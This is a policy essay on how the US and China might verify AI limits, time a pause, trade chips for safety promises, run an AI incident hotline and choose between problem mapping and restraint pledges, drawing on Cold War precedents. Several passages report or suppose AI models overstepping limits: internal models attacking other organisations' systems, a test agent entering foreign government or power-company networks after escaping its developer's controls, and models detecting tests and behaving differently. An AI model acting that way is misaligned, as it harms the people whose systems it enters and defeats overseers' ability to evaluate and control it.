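### What an AI limit could count

Lewis thinks it is too early for thresholds. Export rules for missiles can use payload and range, he writes, but nobody understands AI well enough to choose numbers that would last. Ideally governments would ban dangerous AI directly, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "currently intractable" for the same reason and propose looking for large training runs instead. The size of a training run is only a rough measure of what an AI system can do, as tonnage was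 for navies. There are at least four candidates for such a measure of AI.

| Unit | What a limit would miss | How well the other side could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power: chips or data centres | Better algorithms; what the chips are doing | Well for large sites, badly for small ones |
| Training runs: total operations | Small experiments; later improvements to a finished model | Well only where inspectors can monitor the chips |
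| Test results | Abilities that testers don't find or a model hides | Only with access to the model and an agreed test |
| Releases | Models that a company uses internally | Easily for public releases |

Computing power has attracted the most work, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that inspectors would have three jobs: following new chips from the factory, making sure that known chips do only permitted work, and finding hidden chips.

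New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies are involved in making them. Production depends on ASML's lithography machines and on specialized memory from only three companies, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. For chips they already know about, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and repeat declared training runs, and they could cut the power if they were still unsure. These checks would require both governments to let the inspectors in, an assumption that Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine.

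Hidden chips are the weak point in checking limits. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but has located the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling systems are large. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site might also conceal one that uses much more than 10 megawatts.

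Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. Four published proposals would forbid training runs above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Suppose each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its maximum. A secret site could then reach the thresholds in these times:

| Hidden H100 chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
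| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

The highest limit is much easier to check than the lowest, because a site at the edge of what satellites can find would need eight years to break the highest limit but only three days to break the lowest.

The limit would not stay useful for long, though, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in a little over three years. The hidden site with 10,000 chips could then train it in under ten months without breaking the limit. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would make cheating easier.

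The two governments could try to limit AI research itself, but small experiments would be hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and no known method could find every group of eight chips in the world. Scher therefore focuses on researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. The paper's 28 checking methods include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Some of these would be hard to accept in either country, and they would lose much of their value once AI systems did most of the research.

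Even the definition of an AI chip needs work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines it as one that "efficiently executes computational operations" for developing or running AI. That is fine for a research paper, but a treaty would need a number for "efficiently". Without one, manufacturers would design chips that fell just below whatever inspectors took the word to mean, much as the naval powers designed cruisers to fall just within treaty limits.

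Limits based on test results address the danger most directly. A government could promise, for example, that no company would release a model that gave untrained people more than a set amount of help with biological weapons. The two sides would need a common test and someone to run it. Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. A developer could also train a model to pass a known test, and a model that detects the test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

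Model releases are the easiest stage of AI development to observe, and Washington already controls some of them. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the American system a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide who gets which model. But a limit on releases would have prevented neither of the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which internal models attacked other organisations' systems.

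A first agreement could combine a high limit on the size of training runs with a ban on releasing models that fail an agreed test. Each government could largely check compliance with the limit by satellite, and could download and test the other country's openly released models itself. These checks would miss small secret projects, so the agreement would suit governments that mainly worried about the largest models and about criminals using open ones.

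### How long a pause could last, and how to leave it

Even a limit that works at first may become harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly started again on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, so the leader would have time to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that started again after two years would need only 5.7 months.

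The less time the countries have to respond, the more they have to spend on monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them once they have less than 6.9 months to respond, which happens after about 19 months.

| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
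| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These numbers come from assumed costs and speeds, so they are not a forecast. They also leave out the security risk of letting foreign inspectors see important sites, which would make agreement harder. However, the mechanism seems sound. The window shrinks because the stock of computing power grows, so a pause in training would last longer if the two countries also limited how many chips they added.

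The notice a country must give before leaving an agreement should depend on how fast a rival can build. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He wants members to be able to leave in time if a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to compete. Most arms agreements have required three to six months' notice. The naval treaty required two years, which gave the other parties more warning, but a government might cheat rather than wait that long if it feared an outsider.

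Finke also wants a way to relax the limits if the danger passes. None of the treaties he examined sets conditions for ending it once the parties have reached their goal. He suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue.

### Chips in exchange for safety promises

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chip controls China had objected to in Geneva in 2024 were not up for negotiation in New York in September 2026. Still, the obvious bargain would be for the US to sell China more chips in exchange for China accepting limits on dangerous AI.

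According to The Wire China, which interviewed him, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in a New York Times op-ed that US chip export controls have failed and that the United States and China should make a safety agreement, as the Cold War rivals did on nuclear weapons. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him as calling the controls "an act of aggression" and something Washington could compromise on. The analyst Paul Triolo argues more narrowly that tightening the controls while accusing China of theft will make technical talks harder.

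Most American experts in this debate oppose the trade, including MacCarthy and Schonander at Brookings. Singer also opposes a wider grand bargain on AI, which he considers unrealistic and undesirable. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out with less testing. That may be true, but Anthropic competes with those models.

Chinese writers want acceptable terms for chip sales as well as more chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", but is wary of Washington's terms. In May, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. It wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised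 fears of tampering and hidden access. Nvidia had delivered none when the article appeared. The article considers China unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access, and notes that Chinese companies already supplied more than 41% of the domestic market in 2025.

Some in Beijing also suspect that AI safety is a pretext for containment. A column in Jewish World Review describes officials who fear it could become one more reason for restrictions, and quotes Xi's July warning against "overstretching the national security concept." McGuire's plan, which uses tighter chip controls to get China to negotiate, would confirm that fear.

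The trade is also hard to enforce, because Washington can't take chips back if Beijing later drops its promise. It could deliver them in small batches, or sell chips that stop working without a regular licence, but Chinese buyers are afraid of chips that Washington can switch off. More chips would also make a pause harder to maintain. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

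A smaller exchange could follow the 1922 bargain, in which Japan accepted fewer battleships partly because the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications nearby. Neither had to hand anything over. Washington could promise not to tighten chip controls further while China kept to an agreed limit. Beijing would gain some predictability, and Washington could withdraw the promise if China broke the limit. This probably wouldn't satisfy McGuire, who wants the loopholes closed first, or Chinese companies that want the best chips now. The US government has also made such a promise less believable by adding new restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

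## Alert channels and standing bodies that keep talks going

If Washington promised not to tighten its chip controls, US officials would sooner or later close a loophole, Beijing would regard that as a new restriction, and the two sides would need somewhere to argue about it. Governments that meet every few months need a line for urgent warnings between meetings, named people who answer it, a regular review of what went wrong, and a place to complain. The United States and the Soviet Union had all of these by the end of 1972. The United States and China have agreed on several lines, but Chinese officials have often not answered them.

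### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegraph. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who could only hope the telegraph messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose teleprinters over telephones so each side could write in its own language and take time to translate. Operators tested the line every hour.

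Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, President Johnson told Premier Kosygin why aircraft were leaving a nearby US carrier. Soviet forces might have seen the aircraft but could not have known their purpose from observation alone.

The line was less useful when one side had something to hide. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, and Carter did not believe him. Ruhl also cautions that the hotline's overall effect is hard to judge, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without it.

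In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Including unexplained incidents was sensible because it let a government send a warning before it knew the cause.

### Yearly reviews at sea and a commission for complaints

American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. On May 25, 1972, the two navies' chiefs signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow. It required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, but it did not limit how many ships either navy had. Naval attachés passed on reports of incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

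Those meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, although a quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 session. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement worked best at preventing accidents, which both navies wanted to avoid, but could not settle a dispute over who had the right to sail there.

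In December 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled complaints about compliance with that year's arms limits. It met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. When American satellites photographed unexpected new silos in Soviet missile fields, US officials asked about them at the commission. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control, and later intelligence supported this explanation. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from space, and the US Air Force made the shelters smaller.

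The commission failed to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, in which the Soviet Union could not have answered honestly without admitting a violation. A body that hears complaints in private can clear up misunderstandings, but it can do little about a government that knowingly cheats. Clearing up misunderstandings may be enough for the current AI dialogue, which sets no limits for a government to violate.

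### Why Chinese officials do not pick up

The United States and China opened a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that China did not answer American calls on the leaders' line after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence link unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Calls on that link also require 48 hours' notice.

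In the balloon case, China's Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. China's reluctance to use hotlines has at least two deeper reasons. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Fortune (2023) reports that Chinese leaders see hotlines as a way for Americans to talk themselves out of the consequences of a provocation. Some Chinese defence scholars also fear that a reliable line would encourage opponents to take more risks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

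But the defence link has reportedly worked at least once. In 2020 Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any attack. China needed the reassurance that time. An AI line would have better prospects if Chinese officials expected to need its warnings as much as American officials did.

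### The AI incident channel of September 2026

At the New York talks, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reports that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" and described the idea as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) says that the two militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

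Each government's public text on the AI channel is a single sentence. Karson and Koh published their more detailed design after the May summit.

| Question | Published by the governments | Proposed by Karson and Koh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers? | No answer | State Department with the US government's AI testing centre; Chinese Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator |
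| What triggers an alert? | "AI incidents"; Bessent says serious ones | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| What follows? | No answer | No binding duties; alerts are voluntary |
| What keeps the line in use? | No answer | Routine technical exchanges between emergencies |

EconoTimes reported on November 17 that these gaps remained, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit in AsiaOne doesn't mention the channel. Officials may have resolved some of them privately.

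Whether anyone answers an alert will depend partly on who staffs the line. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, whereas Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. The record since 1999 suggests that such quarrels can disrupt civilian lines too, but a regulator could at least discuss a malfunction without appearing to negotiate about Taiwan. China has a natural contact in Sun Xiaobo, who led its side in the 2023 nuclear talks and coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry. The United States has no single office that handles both AI and arms control.

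The proposed trigger seems too narrow. An agent that enters a foreign power company's computers and does nothing there causes no damage that needs a large-scale response, but a government could mistake the intrusion for preparation for war. A better test would be whether the other side might take the incident for an attack.

### An AI agent breaks into a foreign network

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally. Suppose an American company's test agent had instead entered the network of a Chinese electricity company.

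Suppose an AI agent breaks into a network on Monday. On Wednesday the company notices strange traffic in its logs, stops the agent and works out which machines it reached, but the US government still knows nothing. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) identifies this as the main difference from the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which still exchange short, standardised messages around the clock. Those centres report what governments themselves do, such as launching a missile, whereas AI companies hold the facts about their own models. Some of this year's intrusions came to light only because companies reported them.

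Once the company calls Washington, technical staff have to confirm that its agent was responsible. Intelligence agencies will also ask whether the United States is spying on the same network, because a warning will prompt Chinese engineers to search it. Both are reasons to delay the warning, but if the engineers find the intrusion first, they will see American software inside their power supply with no explanation for it.

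Jiang suggests that a hotline message could call an AI operation accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A first message might therefore be short:

> Since Monday an AI agent under test at a US company has entered computers at the addresses below. The US government did not order this. The company has stopped the agent. We do not yet know whether it left anything running. Please check these machines. We will write again within 12 hours.

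The message leaves out how the agent escaped its developer's controls, because that would reveal a weakness in American security. It also leaves out the software flaw that let the agent in. The electricity company needs to know about the flaw to protect itself, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of American systems. Washington could tell the software's maker first and give Beijing the details once a repair was available. The Chinese network would remain exposed for those hours or days, and Beijing might resent the delay.

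China should reply to an alert in two parts. A duty officer needs standing permission to confirm receipt within minutes, without giving an opinion, and the leadership can then take days to prepare a political response. Without that confirmation, American officials could not tell whether silence meant anger, continuing deliberation or a broken line.

Beijing also has to decide whether to believe the message, since a government caught spying would call it an accident too. Chinese engineers can check whether the addresses match their own logs and whether the activity stopped when Washington said it did. A spy agency could pass both checks, but it would have to give up its access to the network.

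If Chinese engineers discover the intrusion first, their message is even easier to misread. Saying "Your agent attacked us" would likely prompt a denial. Asking whether any American test had touched certain addresses would be less hostile, though it would still show Washington what Chinese monitoring can detect. Karson and Koh want to limit the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution, the formal naming of a culprit. That rule would help here, provided both sides could raise accusations elsewhere.

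### Is 72 hours fast enough?

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours for serious AI incidents. New York's AI safety law sets a similar deadline for companies. The article says this would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but the comparison is loose. Under World Health Organization rules, countries must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires notice "forthwith".

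In the example, a 72-hour reporting deadline counted from when the company noticed the intrusion would fall on Saturday. If Washington then took a day to write its message, Beijing would hear on Sunday, six days after the break-in. Baptista and Chen describe experts who worry about governments having only minutes to decide whether they are under attack. No reporting deadline can help in that time. For such cases, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

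Seventy-two hours is a reasonable deadline for a first written account, but a warning should go out sooner. European cybersecurity law already requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Under an AI channel, governments could ask companies to call them within a few hours of discovering that an agent had entered a foreign system, and could pass on a bare warning the same day.

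The Geneva article's list of reportable incidents is too broad. It sensibly includes stolen model weights and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, but also behaviour outside intended limits, which covers many minor test failures. If a hundred alerts a month concerned trivial errors, duty officers would learn to ignore the line. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting, which follows a specific event, from informal, continuing information sharing. Minor failures could be discussed in these routine exchanges, which would also give the people at each end a reason to get to know each other.

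### A permanent technology board

Triolo and Qian, in *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, propose a permanent Board of Technology Stability. It would cover export controls, AI, biosecurity, critical minerals and supply chains, and include a standing dialogue between technical experts. They argue that these subjects now affect one another, but separate agencies handle them. China's restrictions on rare earths, for example, followed American restrictions on chips. The two governments already have a Board of Trade and plan a Board of Investment, so the form would be familiar.

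However, much of the proposed work is for Washington alone. The board would review export-control thresholds to ensure they kept protecting strategic technology, and American officials are unlikely to do that with Chinese officials present. A joint board would also discuss chips and safety in the same meeting, so a dispute over rare earths could delay a discussion of AI accidents. The September list of outcomes includes a trade council and the AI dialogue but no technology board.

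Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a narrower standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They model it on the regular US-China military talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998. A weakness of that model is that Beijing cancelled the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting through worse crises, probably because both navies operated near each other's coasts, whereas China mostly objects to American ships near its own.

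The risk from AI is more evenly shared, since either country's agents could end up in the other's networks. The narrower body is the better choice for now. It could review incidents twice a year and hear complaints about late or misleading alerts. The alert line should keep working even if one side cancels a review.

### Connecting the EU

If the agent in the example had passed through a rented server in Frankfurt on its way to China, German investigators would hold part of the evidence, and Washington and Beijing might not know that Europe was involved. The EU could receive such warnings over a third line, or contribute what companies report under EU law.

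Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, covering the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. These reports would arrive too late to serve as alerts but would be excellent material for a review. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems as an early warning system, but the warnings go to market regulators, who are not instructed to contact foreign governments.

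If American developers expected the Commission to pass their accident reports to Beijing, they would report as little as the law allowed, and Washington would object. The Commission could instead send both capitals a short summary without the company's name or technical details, and keep the full report for European investigators.

A line through Brussels could also carry messages when the direct US-China line goes quiet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) notes that China often uses go-betweens, as it did in the early 1970s before direct talks with Washington. But relayed warnings are easy to dismiss. In 1950 China warned through India's ambassador that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, and War on the Rocks notes that Washington never asked Beijing whether to take such warnings seriously. The United States and China would have to agree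 in advance that a message through Brussels was authentic, and all three would need to test the line regularly.

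## Whether to begin with problem mapping or with restraint pledges

Governments can open an alert line without agreeing on anything else, but they need to decide how to begin their regular sessions. Officials can study the dangers together first and leave pledges for later, or each side can first pledge to hold something back and they can study the dangers during the pause.

### The case for each order

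A government that makes promises before it understands a danger may promise the wrong thing. Suppose Washington and Beijing limited the size of training runs, and the next serious accident came from an agent running on an older model. The limit would have constrained both sides without preventing the accident, and both governments would find it harder to win domestic support for the next promise. Problem mapping risks little more than the experts' time. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that international rules usually develop this way, and points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, which all began with narrow, practical measures. Mapping may also change what leaders want, because a president who learns that a race could end in disaster even for the winner has less reason to race.

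Advocates of pledges answer that the technology keeps advancing while the experts talk. The Center for American Progress calls time "the commodity in shortest supply" for controlling AI, and even a narrow pledge provides some. A pledge that requires a government to give something up also shows that it wants more than talk. A pause with an end date gives the experts a reason to finish, and a ministry that would rather not answer an awkward question has to explain the delay to its own leader. Without a pause, whichever side is ahead can keep asking for better data, and will usually have a respectable scientific reason to do so.

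### When talk alone can help

A simple model shows what talks can and can't change. Two governments each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the other gets 0, and the one that races gets 3 in the first version of the model.

| Trust table | The other side restrains | The other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
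| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A leader who puts *p* at 50% should race, and one who puts it at 80% should choose restraint (3.2 against 2.8). Raising the estimate from 50% to 80% therefore changes the decision, even if neither side's capabilities have changed.

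Now suppose racing alone pays 5.

| Temptation table | The other side restrains | The other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every *p*. Even a leader who is certain of the other side's restraint does better by racing, so no assurance can make restraint the better choice. Both sides race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the situation in the trust table a coordination game.

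Reassurances are also of limited value in the trust table, because a government that has decided to race still does better if its rival holds back (3 instead of 2) and so has every reason to sound sincere. Officials who want to be believed need to provide some evidence.

In the temptation table, the payoffs themselves have to change, which can happen in at least two ways. Detection could change them if a government had an even chance of catching a secret racer early enough to join the race, after which each side would get 2. A shared danger could also change them if leaders came to believe that any race, by one side or both, carried a risk that lowered each side's payoff by 2.

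| Change to the temptation table | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both race | Chance of the other side's restraint that makes restraint worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0 | 2 | No chance is high enough |
| Even odds of early detection | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | Above 67% |
| A shared danger that costs each side 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Above 67% |
| Both | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | Above 29% |

Detection needs some form of verification, but experts can establish through discussion that a danger is shared. So problem mapping can help even here, if it changes leaders' views of the danger and not only of each other.

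### Which table fits AI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for whether two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or can cooperate. The first country to develop AI that can replace people in most mental work gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country cuts corners, both lose *c*. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country still comes first against one that cuts corners. Two equally careful countries each have a one-in-two chance of coming first, so a country that alone cuts corners raises its expected result by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they can cooperate, provided each trusts the other to do the same.

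Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the careful country still wins one race in four. Haste then adds 0.25 × 8 = 2, so cooperation is possible if a shared danger reduces the payoff by more than 2. But if leaders think first place is worth 50, because the winner could dominate the loser for good, haste adds 0.25 × 48 = 12. Leaders' belief that a lead would be decisive can therefore move AI from the trust table to the temptation table even if the technology stays the same.

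That belief may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects arguments on both sides. Some analysts fear that a far superior AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such plans even if a superintelligence made them. Others expect spies to erase any lead.

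Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that states already face a problem of trust, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If that doubt is right, trade rewards and sanctions will not persuade a leader who believes their state would do better by racing while the others hold back.

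Leaders' public statements support both tables. Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, seems to fit the temptation table. Bessent's remark in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't seems closer to the trust table with a low *p*. The Center for American Progress saw some hope in that remark, since Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's calculation.

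Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the Chinese government as determined to race to superintelligence. The Center for American Progress suspects that Communist Party leaders worry less about Chinese labs than about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing would have a reason to want American restraint, but not necessarily to restrain Chinese developers.

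One leader who sees the temptation table is enough to start a race, because that leader will race whatever the other does, and the other then does better by racing too (a payoff of 2 instead of 0). Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this assumption among the model's limitations.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the two countries to differ in strength. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be for each side to prefer pausing. The incentive to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level, which is discouraging now that Chinese models have almost caught up. They also find a case in which the leading country pauses out of fear and the other races to overtake it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path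 to Artificial General Intelligence*, is even more pessimistic. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

Probably no single table fits all of AI. Leaders who believe a decisive lead is possible will be hard to reassure about frontier development as a whole. But a country gains almost nothing by being the only one to release, for example, an experimental hacking agent onto the open internet. The trust table fits activities like that much better, so talks are more likely to succeed if they start with them.

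### Experts first, then a halt: the test ban in 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued about the same choice before they negotiated the nuclear test ban, and they tried every format over the next five years. Fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular around the world, especially after an American bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. The Soviet government had long wanted to stop the tests first and work out inspections later. The American government wanted a working control system first, as Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

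On March 31, 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. The United States was weeks away from starting its own series. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick and proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev objected that stopping tests was a political question and that technical talks would only delay an end to testing. He gave in after Eisenhower wrote that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect".

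According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two governments understood that sentence differently. Soviet officials thought a treaty would follow the studies, while American officials thought the studies would show whether a treaty was possible.

The experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. They agreed fairly easily that governments could detect tests in the air and at sea. Underground tests were harder to detect because earthquakes send out similar waves, and the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier. Their proposals for a network of listening posts varied widely.

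| Proposal | Land posts | Underground explosions it would identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing earthquake stations only | None | 90% from 20 kilotons, 50% from 5 kilotons, 5% from 1 kiloton |
| Soviet | 100–110, spaced for tests in the air | Left to existing stations, which Soviet experts thought good enough |
| American calculation | About 650 | 90% from 1 kiloton |
| British compromise | 160–170 | 90% from 5 kilotons |

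They recommended a system based on the British compromise, but did not agree on who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, or on how many such tremors there would be. Soviet experts expected 20 a year and American experts 100.

Problem mapping worked best at the 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva. In seven weeks it gave the American, British and Soviet governments a common set of numbers, and the day after it ended Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from October 31, when treaty negotiations would open. But the experts' report appeared to resolve more than it did. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, complained that the experts had not discussed how a country might deliberately hide a test.

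All three countries then carried out as many tests as they could before the deadline. The halt that followed lasted almost three years, and the negotiators never had a quieter time to work.

### New data and two sets of answers, 1959

A few of the American tests in that last rush took place underground, and their results undermined the experts' estimates. In January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, where the experts had estimated 20 to 100. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity could produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked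 why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it.

Soviet scientists did not agree to discuss the new data until November. Barth describes weeks of argument over the same handful of explosions, with these results:

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average magnitude of Blanca, one of the October tests | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
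| Earthquakes a year at least that large | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable, while the Americans used all the readings. Barth found no evidence that either group was insincere, yet every scientist's position matched his nationality. Even Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory.

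The American estimates were far too high. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes would occur in the Soviet Union and China each year. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the real number was about zero.

This round of technical work had one lasting benefit, which was that the American government began to spend heavily on seismology, but it badly hurt the negotiations. The experts had no agreed way to revise their conclusions when new data arrived, so the Soviet side treated the 1958 report as binding while the American side treated it as open to revision. Treaty negotiations were also already under way, so by late 1959 a small change in an estimate could decide how many inspectors would enter the Soviet Union. The estimates made in 1958 had no such direct consequence.

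### A lost treaty and new tests, 1960–61

Eisenhower let his formal promise expire at the end of 1959, but said he would give notice before the United States tested again. The halt continued without a written agreement, an end date or verification.

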